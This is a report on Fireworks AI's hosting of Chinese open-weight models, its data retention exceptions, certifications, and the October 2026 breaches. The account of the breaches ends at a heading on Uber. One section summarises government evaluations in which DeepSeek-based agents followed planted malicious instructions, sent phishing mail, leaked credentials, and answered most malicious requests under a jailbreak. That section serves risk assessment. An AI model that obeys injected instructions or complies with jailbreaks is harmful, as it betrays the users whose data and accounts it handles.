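# Fireworks AI's terms on data retention, privacy compliance and acceptable use

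## Why companies run Chinese models through Fireworks, and what it promises them

Fireworks AI is an American company that runs other developers' AI models on servers it controls and sells access to them. Its business is inference, or running a trained model on a prompt to produce an output. Lin Qiao, who had led the group at Meta that developed the PyTorch software, founded the company in 2022 with six others. In July 2026 it announced that it had annualised revenue of more than $1 billion and was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day (Bordeaux, 2026, *Fireworks AI*). A token is a word or part of a word, and most providers bill by it. Fireworks's customers included Samsung, Uber, Notion and DoorDash. Also in July, investors put in $1.5 billion at a valuation of $17.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*).

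Fireworks sells inference in two main forms. Serverless customers share machines and pay per token, with no hardware to configure. Dedicated customers rent machines reserved for them, and either pay by the second or buy reserved enterprise capacity. Bordeaux says dedicated machines offer stronger isolation and more control, and recommends them for regulated work.

Fireworks mostly offers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so companies other than the developer can run them. The best of these now tend to be Chinese. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that a Chinese lab had released the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Price is part of the appeal, though not for every model. In August 2026 PromptArmor's *Identifying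 international model use in third party vendors* listed the developers' prices for a million tokens of output: $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cost $15, the same as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5. Some buyers prefer using the Chinese models. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, moved many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch and told Fortune (2026) that it seemed "snappier" than Claude Fable.

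### Where a prompt goes

A model's weights are the file of numbers that training produced. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough suitable chips can load the file and run the model without connecting to the developer. Companies can use Kimi K3, for example, through Moonshot's own paid service, on their own machines with free software, or through Fireworks, which also sells through Microsoft's Foundry marketplace, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

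If a lawyer pastes a client's contract into DeepSeek's own service, the text goes to machines that DeepSeek operates, and what happens to it depends on DeepSeek's terms and the Chinese law that binds the company. If she uses a DeepSeek model on Fireworks, the text goes to a data centre where Fireworks runs its own copy of the weights, and DeepSeek receives neither the contract nor the answer. She still has to trust Fireworks with the contract, but Fireworks is an American supplier that she can sue and whose terms she can negotiate.

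### The DeepSeek FAQ

Fireworks AI presented this case to customers in an FAQ about DeepSeek V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous at the start of 2025. Four of its answers are relevant here.

Fireworks said that it hosted the models unaltered, serving them at full precision without quantization (storing the weights as coarser numbers, which saves memory and can change the outputs) and adding no system prompt or moderation of its own. It said that its servers for these models were in North America and the EU, and that it ran the models on its own infrastructure without forwarding requests to DeepSeek's service. It also said that DeepSeek had no access to customers' requests or outputs, which goes a little further, since a host could run a model itself and still hand over its logs. Fireworks added that it kept no prompts or outputs by default, a policy known as zero data retention.

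These are a vendor's answers about two old models. A buyer who depends on full-precision weights cannot assume that the answer for R1 holds for a model released this autumn, and should get it in writing. Fireworks advertises US hosting and zero data retention for its current models, but its pages differ on whether each is standard or optional. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* offers regulated customers "US-hosted inference and zero data retention" as guarantees. A webinar page with the same title describes the model as "US-hosted, with zero-data-retention options". A product page covering Kimi K3, GLM and DeepSeek promises zero data retention and "US-hosted options". The technical documentation is a better guide than any of these pages.

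### Whether a customer can fix the region

"North America and the EU" covers more than the United States, and Fireworks AI's general network is wider still. In *General support*, the company says it runs deployments in the US, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific. An older copy of its documentation explains that the system sent serverless requests to whichever region was fastest and available, and that customers had "no way to pin" them to one region. Anyone with a residency requirement had to rent dedicated machines. Opper's *Fireworks*, a reseller's page, still describes the service that way.

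Fireworks AI now sells US-only serverless versions of some models, including Kimi K3, at a 10% premium, and refers customers who want EU-only service to its sales staff. Customers can also set a residency region for a whole account, though the default is "None". Once a customer picks a region, the system rejects any request that does not match it. This helps with compliance but breaks applications that still call the ordinary model names. Fireworks AI's *Data residency* also describes a field that restricts a single request to US machines and returns an error if the model has none there. Fireworks calls that field deprecated elsewhere in its documentation, so the account setting is safer to build on.

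Even with dedicated machines, a customer who wants American servers has to select them when creating the deployment. Fireworks AI spreads deployments across several regions by default and may move them, and one of the groupings a customer can choose is "GLOBAL".

Azure's data residency commitments do not cover Kimi K3 when a customer picks it from Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, though buyers may well assume they do. Microsoft's listing, *FW-Kimi-K3*, warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems and that Foundry's residency documentation does not apply. Microsoft's *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Pro* carries the same warning for DeepSeek's model.

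### How customers pass the promise on

Companies that build products on Fireworks have repeated its assurances to their own users, usually in looser words. When a user asked about DeepSeek and privacy on the forum of Cursor, an AI code editor, the company replied that it ran DeepSeek V3 on infrastructure from Fireworks, under an existing agreement that met its privacy and security policies. The reply, in Cursor's *Privacy policy of Deepseek*, ends by saying that Cursor does not use DeepSeek's own API "but instead run the model ourselves!" The point about the API addressed the user's concern, but "ourselves" overstates Cursor's role, since Fireworks ran the model under a contract with Cursor.

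Hebbia, which sells document analysis to financial firms, met the same worry in sales meetings. A former product manager there told Asplund, in *Fireworks AI customer at Hebbia*, that users unfamiliar with AI "were terrified" that their data would somehow reach DeepSeek, even though Hebbia ran the model through Fireworks. Hebbia's pitch to chief information officers, who signed the contracts, came to include the assurance that it could offer open models securely and that DeepSeek would retain nothing. Ordinary analysts using the product never saw the name Fireworks. The former manager called DeepSeek "more of a novelty", and its traffic was tiny beside the 50 to 100 billion tokens that Hebbia sent to other providers. Hebbia mainly valued Fireworks for its speed, since new models appeared in the catalogue within a day and the sales team could promise them at once. The interview is good evidence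 that the reassurance about data helps sell the product, but not that anyone audited it.

Portkey, which makes software for routing requests between models, announced its integration by asking whether readers wanted to use DeepSeek R1 "in the US". Portkey may have meant customers in the US or servers in the US. A hurried reader will assume servers, but the FAQ contained no promise of US servers. Airbnb's statement is more careful, but it also doesn't specify where the servers are. Airbnb said in a November 2026 Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, that it runs its few Chinese models "only through approved US-based service providers". Fireworks is based in the US but has servers in Asia.

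### What the host cannot change

If all these promises are true and the customer has set the region correctly, the developer in China receives nothing. A buyer might still have good reason to refuse the model, because of how it behaves or because a law forbids it.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the behaviour of three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports on agents, which are programs in which a model acts on a user's behalf by reading mail or running software. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique,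 R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

American hosting keeps prompts away from DeepSeek, but it does not prevent the hijacking that CAISI found. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login credentials, which an agent can do wherever its server is. A hijacked agent could also send the contents of a prompt to an attacker.

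NIST did not say in that announcement whose machines the models ran on, and the models are now old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, is closer to a Fireworks customer's situation, because the evaluators downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, without contacting Z.ai's service. The results were mixed, but better than DeepSeek's. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It resisted attacks tailored to it by an automated system for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American models. It refused most plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. However, it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits for known software flaws, with no criminal purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biological questions far more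 often than the American models did.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without extra safeguards because a company hosting the model itself would run it that way. It did not test commercial hosts and warned that their results might differ, especially on security and safeguards. A host can put filters in front of a model, but Fireworks told its customers that it had added none for V3 and R1. Its promise of unaltered models means that buyers get each model as DeepSeek trained it, including its faults. CAISI's figures are therefore a fair first estimate for a model on Fireworks, but a buyer deploying an agent should repeat the hijacking tests on the deployed system.

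The evidence for Kimi K3 is thinner. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes published the assessment on July 23, before Moonshot released the weights, so they cannot have tested the kind of copy that Fireworks serves.

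Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces, forbids contractors to use "covered artificial intelligence" in performing a contract with the Department of Defense. The definition depends on who made the model. It covers any AI that DeepSeek or its parent High Flyer developed, along with successors and the work of certain affiliates, and does not exempt copies that run in American data centres. A defence contractor who uses DeepSeek V4 Pro through Fireworks for contract work is therefore in breach unless the Secretary of Defense has granted a waiver.

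It is less clear whether the ban covers Kimi and GLM. The law firm Freshfields, in its briefing *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), interprets the ban as covering AI from any company domiciled in China. The enacted text is narrower. It tells the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against such companies' models where they pose a risk to national security, and it binds contractors only if he issues that guidance, so contractors have to find out whether he has. Freshfields also expects that subcontractors and suppliers will have to certify that they comply, with liability for false claims if they are wrong. A software firm several steps away from the Pentagon could therefore create a legal problem for a customer through its choice of model. Private contracts can contain similar bans, and their wording about the developer also needs checking.

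### The dispute over American hosting

Some critics object to the business of hosting Chinese models, however well Fireworks protects its customers' data. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a commentary that Fortune ran in November, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) argue that American infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread. They point out that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for users abroad. American providers, including Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten, fill the gap. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China offered DeepSeek's latest model. In their view, wider use increases Beijing's influence and brings money to Chinese laboratories.

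Fireworks AI tells customers that the Kimi K3 licence permits use, modification, fine-tuning and sale. Bresnick and his co-authors note that Moonshot also requires companies that serve the model and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it. Fireworks has fifty times that revenue, so the clause very probably applies to it. If so, a customer who chose an American host to avoid dealing with a Chinese laboratory may be helping to pay one without realising it.

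The industry's general defence is an open letter from July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose many signatories include Fireworks, Notion and Uber. They argue that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier, and let outside researchers inspect a model to find and fix its flaws. They add that closed models also suffer breaches and misuse that outsiders cannot see, but concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released. This is a respectable defence of open models, but it does not answer the objection to Chinese ones. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a critical essay from a Washington think tank, observes that the letter "manages not to mention China at all". The signatories also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's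 source of revenue helps to predict its position on open weights. The letter should be read closely for that reason, as should the arguments of the closed laboratories on the other side.

A better reply is that if American hosts withdrew, users might move to worse ones. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, which competes with Chinese models, wrote that scaring the large cloud companies away from them would "drive startups to sketchier providers" (quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*). The weights are already public and nobody can recall them. If startups would otherwise run Kimi K3 on a worse host or on Moonshot's own service, Fireworks' withdrawal would expose more data and hardly slow the model's spread. The critics are right if startups would switch to an American model instead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told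 Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the best open models and the best Chinese models largely overlap, which suggests that companies set on open weights would have few American substitutes. Nobody in this argument has measured how many companies are set on open weights and how many just want something cheap.

Axios reported that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The order would have applied to Fireworks and presumably raised its prices. By mid-November 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported, officials had imposed no restrictions on Chinese AI companies but were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, which uses approved American providers,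 was one of the companies officials had in mind.

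## Checking what Fireworks stores, feature by feature

Fireworks applies zero data retention to ordinary requests to open-weight models by default. In its *Zero data retention* policy, as of December 2026, Fireworks says it does not "log or store prompt or generation data for open models" unless the user explicitly opts in. Generation data means the model's output. Before relying on this promise, a buyer has to check the model, the feature, the account's settings and the seller, because any of these can mean the promise doesn't cover a request.

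### What happens to one request

Suppose an insurer's software sends Fireworks a policyholder's letter and asks for a summary. It uses chat completions, the ordinary way of calling a model, in which the software sends the whole conversation with each request. Fireworks holds the letter and the summary in volatile memory, which is erased when the machine loses power, and writes neither to disk. It keeps the summary only until the request ends.

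The letter may stay longer because of the prompt cache. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a page of instructions, so Fireworks keeps the processed version for reuse. It does this by default for every model, and it caches the entire prompt, not only the shared part. Fireworks says in its retention policy that cached data can last "several minutes". It describes that as the usual minimum in its technical guide to caching, and says that prompts can stay for up to several hours, depending on the model, the load and the configuration. A risk assessment should use the longer figure. The cache doesn't break the promise, since it is also in volatile memory. But a buyer whose own rules forbid keeping any data after the request ends would need Fireworks to agree to stricter terms.

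Each serverless customer has a separate cache. On a dedicated deployment, all requests share one cache by default, which matters if a software company serves several clients from the same machines. One client cannot read another's prompts through the cache, but could learn from an unusually fast reply that someone had recently sent a particular prompt. Fireworks calls this risk minor. Customers can remove it by adding an isolation key, which stops requests with different keys from sharing cached data.

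Fireworks does log metadata, and its policy gives the number of tokens in a request as an example. According to Fireworks AI's September 2026 documentation, each row of a billing export contains the account's email address, the start and end times, the model and the token counts. An example script in the documentation fetches six months of these records, so Fireworks evidently keeps them far longer than it keeps any prompt. The records show when somebody sent the insurer's letter and roughly how long it was, but not what it contained.

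### Which model handles the prompt

Fireworks makes this promise for open models, but some prompts sent to Fireworks go to closed ones. Fireworks AI's *Overview* of Nexus, its product for teams of programmers, describes an optional router that sends simple prompts to open models and hard ones to closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8, for which the customer supplies its own credentials. In its data residency guide, Fireworks AI says that calls made through a Claude or ChatGPT sign-in follow that provider's policies and may run outside the United States. One coding session can therefore fall under two retention policies, and the programmer may not notice the switch.

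It is less clear whether zero retention covers a private model that a company uploads, because such a model is not obviously "open". Elsewhere in its documentation, Fireworks applies zero retention to inference without limiting it to open models. Fireworks probably intends this broader policy, but a customer with private weights should get it confirmed in writing.

### The Responses API

The Responses API is the exception that customers are most likely to trigger by accident, because it stores conversations by default. It lets software continue a conversation by citing the ID of the previous reply, which works only if Fireworks has kept the conversation. Each record contains the user's prompts, the model's replies and the tools that the model called. Fireworks deletes these records within 30 days and often much sooner. According to its API guide, it holds them in a cache and may drop them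 within about an hour, so developers shouldn't count on them in conversations with long gaps.

If a company makes 1,000 stored calls a day and Fireworks keeps each record for the full 30 days, the company will have 30,000 records on file after a month, and the total will then stay level. If Fireworks deletes each record after an hour and the calls are spread evenly through the day, about 42 will be on file at any time. The company cannot know in advance which figure will be closer, so it should plan for 30,000. It can avoid having any of these records on file by setting store=False on every call.

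With store=False, the developer's software must keep the conversation history and send it again with each call. Fireworks AI's *Responses API* gives an example in which a follow-up question fails because the earlier reply was not stored. The setting applies only to the call that includes it, so it doesn't remove existing records. Customers can remove those with a delete call, which Fireworks AI's *Delete Response* describes as immediate and permanent. The call needs each response's ID, but customers can list their stored responses, so a short script can delete them all. A failed lookup afterwards shows only that the API no longer returns the record, and the customer has to trust Fireworks that no other copy exists.

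Fireworks instructs developers to connect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through the Responses API instead of chat completions. A company that does so could store data without anyone having decided to, so it should check whether the agent turns storage off.

Tools need a separate check. If a request names an outside tool server, Fireworks calls that server while the model is working and returns the results to the model. The server's operator receives whatever the model sends and may keep it, even when the customer has set store=False.

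### Batch jobs and opt-in logging

The Batch API runs a large set of prompts as a single job, and Fireworks excludes it from zero retention because it can't work without files. The customer uploads a dataset of prompts, and Fireworks writes the answers to an output dataset. The output dataset also contains a file of failed requests, according to Fireworks AI's guide to batch inference. The retention policy sets no deletion date for any of these files. A customer who uses batch jobs for confidential text should delete both datasets after downloading the results and ask how long Fireworks keeps them otherwise.

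Exceptions like these are normal. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* also excludes batch files and stored conversations, because those services need to keep data to work. OpenAI sets retention rules for each endpoint and warns that some may keep data even for customers who have turned on zero retention. Unlike OpenAI, Fireworks applies zero retention to ordinary requests by default.

Customers can also give up this protection. In the May 2026 version of its policy, *Zero Data Retention*, Fireworks AI said that users could opt in to logging of prompts and outputs for certain advanced features, such as its optimisation tool FireOptimizer. The December version no longer names the tool but keeps the general exception for users who opt in. Neither version gives a deletion date for these logs. In a large company, it matters who has the authority to opt in, because an engineer trying to make a model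 faster could make what the company has told its own clients untrue.

### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's examples, which is hard to do without storing some data. Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* describes three ways to do this, which differ mainly in where the examples are stored.

| Route | Where the training data sits | What Fireworks keeps |
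|---|---|---|
| Managed training | Fireworks's storage on Google Cloud | The dataset until the customer deletes it; checkpoints and traces for 30 days |
| Managed training with the customer's own bucket | The customer's cloud storage, which Fireworks reads during the job | Checkpoints and traces for 30 days |
| Training API | The customer's machines, which send the data in batches of tokens | Checkpoints and traces for 30 days |

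Fireworks keeps checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and traces (logs of the job) so that customers can restart a job or find out why it went badly. Customers can delete an uploaded dataset themselves, but must ask their account team to delete checkpoints or traces early. They must also ask to have the outputs a model generates during reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, deleted.

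Customers can keep a dataset off Fireworks's storage by using their own bucket (a storage area in their own cloud account), and they can revoke access when the job ends. The checkpoints can still be sensitive, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. Customers who use Fireworks's storage can encrypt datasets and checkpoints with their own key and withdraw it later. Residency rules are also weaker for training, because Fireworks enforces the region where a job runs but not where it stores the checkpoints and outputs.

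Fireworks AI's security overview states that sensitive training data "never persists on our platform", but the company's own guide contradicts this for managed training. The guide is the better authority because it lists what Fireworks keeps and for how long.

### The enterprise switch

Setting store=False works only if every developer remembers to do it. Fireworks now offers enterprise customers an account-wide policy that rejects any request or job that would store or log their content. If a developer forgets the setting, the request returns an error and nothing is stored. Only an account administrator can turn the policy on, and it will presumably block batch jobs, which matters to companies that depend on them.

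The switch seems to be recent. Fireworks AI's *Enterprise features* did not include it in August 2026, nor did the longer list in the September documentation. Smaller customers have to enforce the same rule in their own code, for example by sending all traffic through one internal program that sets `store=False`.

### Buying through Microsoft

Fireworks's published policy may not apply to customers who buy its service through Microsoft's Foundry marketplace, where they pay Microsoft. In its setup guide, Microsoft warns that it shares data with Fireworks and that "different compliance and data handling rules will apply". It leaves customers to decide whether the sharing suits them and gives no retention period for prompts. It also excludes the service from its EU Data Boundary, a commitment on where it keeps European customers' data, and tells customers not to use the service for payment card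 data. The guide dates from May 2026, when the service was in preview and Microsoft advised against using it in production.

Fireworks AI is more reassuring in its December sales page, *Frontier open and custom models, inside Azure*. It promises zero retention by default and calls itself a "first-party Microsoft subprocessor", a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf. It adds that it works under Microsoft's terms and is not a third-party vendor that the buyer's procurement team needs to approve. These claims are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's advice to assess the data sharing, and with the warning in Microsoft's model listings that customer data will leave its systems. In its announcement, Microsoft said customers opt in to connect their accounts to "the Fireworks inference cloud". The phrase "inside Azure" fairly describes the billing and sign-in, but it doesn't make clear who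 handles the prompts.

Both companies say that Foundry customers can use the Responses API, but neither the setup guide nor the sales page specifies which company stores the conversation or whether the 30-day limit applies. A buyer should get Microsoft's answers to both questions in the contract.

### How the wording has changed

Fireworks rewrote its retention policy between May and December 2026. The May version began by stating that the company had "Zero Data Retention by default" and ended with a note that every service except the Responses API followed the policy. It did not mention the Batch API, so a careful reader would have concluded that Fireworks kept no data from batch jobs. The December version excludes batch jobs in its opening lines. Batch jobs need stored files to run, so Fireworks probably corrected the description without changing its practice.

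The revision did not correct everything, and the old closing note still appears in December, a few paragraphs below the exclusion that contradicts it. A buyer should rely on the exclusion, because it is specific and fits how batch jobs work. The revision also changed the description of stored responses from being deleted automatically after 30 days to being deleted within 30 days, often earlier.

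We can't tell from the dates whether Fireworks made these changes before or after the breaches of October 2026. The enterprise switch is easier to date because it was missing from the September list, but that doesn't show that the breaches prompted it.

Fireworks has promised more in its marketing than either version of its policy supports. In August 2025, Fireworks AI's *Enterprise grade performance and reliability* told enterprise buyers that the company would "guarantee no data retention", with no exceptions for any feature. A customer who wants that guarantee should ask for a contract that names the features it covers and keep a dated copy of the documentation, because Fireworks has already revised it once this year.

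### Storage and training are separate promises

Fireworks makes a promise about training that is separate from its retention promise and covers data that the retention promise does not. A provider can keep a customer's prompts for a month and never train a model on them, or, at least in principle, train on a prompt as it arrives and keep no copy.

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records in *Fireworks AI Privacy Policy* (2026) that an August 12 revision updated contact addresses and left the commitments on training and retention unchanged. According to ConductAtlas' AI-generated summary of the policy, Fireworks will not use prompts, training data or API inputs to train or improve its models unless the customer explicitly opts in. On that reading, Fireworks may not train on a stored response or an uploaded dataset without that opt-in. Fireworks makes a stricter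 commitment in its fine-tuning guide, where it says it never uses customers' training data for its own or shared models and mentions no opt-in.

This helps a company that worries about its documents resurfacing in someone else's model. It doesn't protect against theft, since attackers can take any stored data, as they did in October. It also doesn't prevent all other uses of personal data. ConductAtlas reports that advertising networks and Fireworks's business partners may track users and use their information for their own marketing. That presumably means account details and browsing, not prompts, but a privacy officer should ask Fireworks exactly which data is included.

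After a user closes their account, Fireworks will "aim to delete" their personal information within 30 days, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas. This is a weaker commitment than the automatic deletion Fireworks promises for stored responses.

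## The certifications, the HIPAA claim and the October 2026 breaches

Fireworks AI offers outside audits as evidence that it protects customers' data. Its security overview lists a SOC 2 Type II report, HIPAA compliance and three ISO certifications (27001, 27701 and 42001). The documents are available through an online Trust Center. A 2025 copy of the documentation described the ISO certifications as in progress, and the current version lists all three as achieved. Attackers got into Fireworks' systems twice in October 2026.

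### What the audits cover

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, the rules and mechanisms it uses to keep data safe. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Fireworks calls itself "certified", a common but inaccurate term, because the auditor issues a report that the buyer has to read and judge. In a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. For example, if a company requires departing staff to lose access within a day, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during the period and check when each account closed.

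The audited company decides much of what the auditor looks at. It writes the system description and chooses which of the institute's five categories the audit covers. Only security is compulsory; the others are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A buyer should first check the report's dates and whether the system description includes the services they plan to use. They should then read the exceptions, which are tests in which a control failed, because an auditor can list several and still give a favourable opinion. The buyer should also check whether the auditor examined the cloud companies that Fireworks rents machines from. Many SOC 2 reports leave such suppliers out, and the buyer then needs the suppliers' own reports.

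ISO, the international standards body, writes the standards, and separate certification firms audit companies and issue the certificates. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. The company has to identify its risks, choose controls to deal with them and keep checking that the controls work. ISO 27701 does the same for personal data. ISO 42001 covers how a company manages the development and use of AI, but a certificate does not show that any particular model is safe or accurate. Buyers can download all three of Fireworks's certificates and should read the scope on each, since a company can certify one product or office and leave out the rest. They should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company adopted and those it decided it did not need.

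### HIPAA and the missing contract

Fireworks says that it "is HIPAA compliant". This is the company's own assessment, because no government body certifies compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The US Department of Health and Human Services enforces the law and can fine companies that break it. It doesn't endorse the private firms that sell HIPAA certifications, and it can still penalise a company that holds one.

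HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with a supplier before the supplier handles patient data for the hospital. In the BAA, the supplier agrees to limit how it uses the data, safeguard it, and report breaches. The law gives the supplier up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital, so many hospitals will want a shorter deadline in the contract.

Zero data retention does not remove the need for a BAA. HIPAA exempts companies that only carry data, such as the postal service or an internet provider, but a company that runs a model on a patient's notes is processing them, even if it keeps no copy.

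Fireworks's security overview does not mention a BAA, so the contract should name the services that the BAA covers. A BAA that covered only ordinary inference would leave a hospital exposed if a developer used the Responses API, ran a batch job or fine-tuned a model, which are the services in which Fireworks stores data. A hospital that buys through Microsoft's marketplace should also check which company is signing the BAA and whether it covers Fireworks. Without a signed BAA, a hospital should not send patient data.

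### Two intrusions

Fireworks discovered on October 6 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the company began notifying customers the next day. It published its first bulletin on October 9. The intruder had reached evaluation jobs, which customers use to test models, in a limited number of accounts. These jobs held API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets and that work like passwords between programs. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

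The second intrusion came on October 24, a day after a security incident at a cloud company that hosts Fireworks's research and development machines. The attacker used that incident to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

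Fireworks disclosed the second intrusion in a bulletin on November 9, which also said the first was much worse than previously reported. Investigators had found that the early October intruder also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The billing information included addresses, invoices, payment records and balances, but not card numbers, which Fireworks does not store. "Incomplete models" could mean partial copies of finished models or models still in training, and a customer with valuable private weights should ask Fireworks which it means.

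According to DoNews's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese summary of the November bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that attackers obtained inference traffic, prompts or outputs. A month earlier it had said the same about datasets, and it was wrong. The newer statement deserves more trust, partly because it followed a month of forensic work by Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It also fits the retention policy, since attackers cannot copy old prompts that Fireworks never wrote to disk. But an attacker inside a provider's systems could in principle read requests as they arrive, and Fireworks said its investigation was continuing. It also isn't obvious whether Fireworks counts conversations stored through the Responses API as inference traffic, so customers who stored them should ask about those records specifically.

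### LLMjacking

Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that practises LLMjacking, which means stealing access to AI models to use or resell it. The victim pays for whatever the thieves or their customers run. In some cases handled by Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm Mandiant, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, according to figures quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

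That motive would explain why the first intruder took API keys. It is a weaker explanation for the theft of datasets and driver's licences, though thieves looking for credentials may copy whatever they can reach and search it later. Fireworks made the attribution itself, and Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) could not confirm it. The motive hardly matters to customers, since stolen data can be sold to anyone. Customers who had stored keys with Fireworks needed to replace them and check their bills from every service the keys gave access to.

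### How Fireworks responded

Fireworks replaced the compromised credentials, isolated the affected systems, restricted network routes and tightened access to stored data. It also removed what 林 describes as unnecessary privileges. Fireworks says in its security overview that it enforces "the principle of least privilege" across all its environments, meaning that each person or program gets only the access it needs. If there were unnecessary privileges to remove in October, the company was not fully following that principle before.

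Fireworks also temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for batch inference and for training on stored datasets. DoNews reports that the Training SDK, which does not retain customers' data, stayed available. Fireworks apparently saw stored data as the main risk, since it restricted the services that depend on stored files and left the others running. Anyone planning to rely on batch jobs may want to check whether the restriction still applies.

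Fireworks says it detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25. But Cursor, a Fireworks customer, was dealing with the attacker until November 1, and Notion, another customer, did not learn until November 6 that its own customers' data might be involved.

### Notion's transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models for its users and classification jobs for Insights, a feature that showed customers how their staff were using Notion's AI. The attackers took chat transcripts from the Insights jobs, affecting fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

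According to Notion (2026), Fireworks told the company on November 2, nine days after the second intrusion, that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6 Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed the final dataset. The transcripts had already been stolen when Notion deleted its data, but the deletion protected whatever else was there.

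Notion calls the transcripts from the vast majority of affected workspaces "unattributable" because they carried no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the results of any tools the AI had used. This makes the theft less harmful, but the contents of a chat can still identify its author, for example when someone pastes in a letter and asks for help with it. Notion sensibly told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had typed into a chat.

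Zero retention could have covered this data if Notion had sent each transcript as an ordinary request to an open model, but the transcripts were in a stored dataset. Notion has not said which Fireworks service it used, but a large classification job is a natural use for the Batch API, which Fireworks excludes from zero retention. Of the three customers, Notion could most plausibly have avoided the loss by calling Fireworks differently.

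### Cursor's shared bucket

Cursor kept its data in its own storage and gave Fireworks a key to a read-only bucket containing records of sessions with its coding agent. The attacker obtained that key and copied data from the bucket. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the records dated mostly from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, which allowed Cursor to train models on them. The records covered fewer than 0.05% of users.

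A few of those records contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's internal tools, archived source code and customer support emails, and on October 29 placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The 0.05% figure understates the damage because it covers only the people whose sessions were in the bucket.

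Zero retention could not have covered these files, because they were in Cursor's own bucket. When Cursor reassured users about DeepSeek earlier, it was referring to live requests, which it says the attacker did not obtain. Cursor has nonetheless moved all its inference away from Fireworks.

The case also shows that a customer who fine-tunes from its own bucket is still exposed if someone steals the supplier's key to it. The customer can reduce the risk by limiting each key to a single dataset and cancelling the key when the job ends. Cursor has since tried to make its suppliers' credentials work only from expected network locations. That would block a stolen key used from elsewhere, but not one used from inside the supplier's own systems.

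### Uber's driver records

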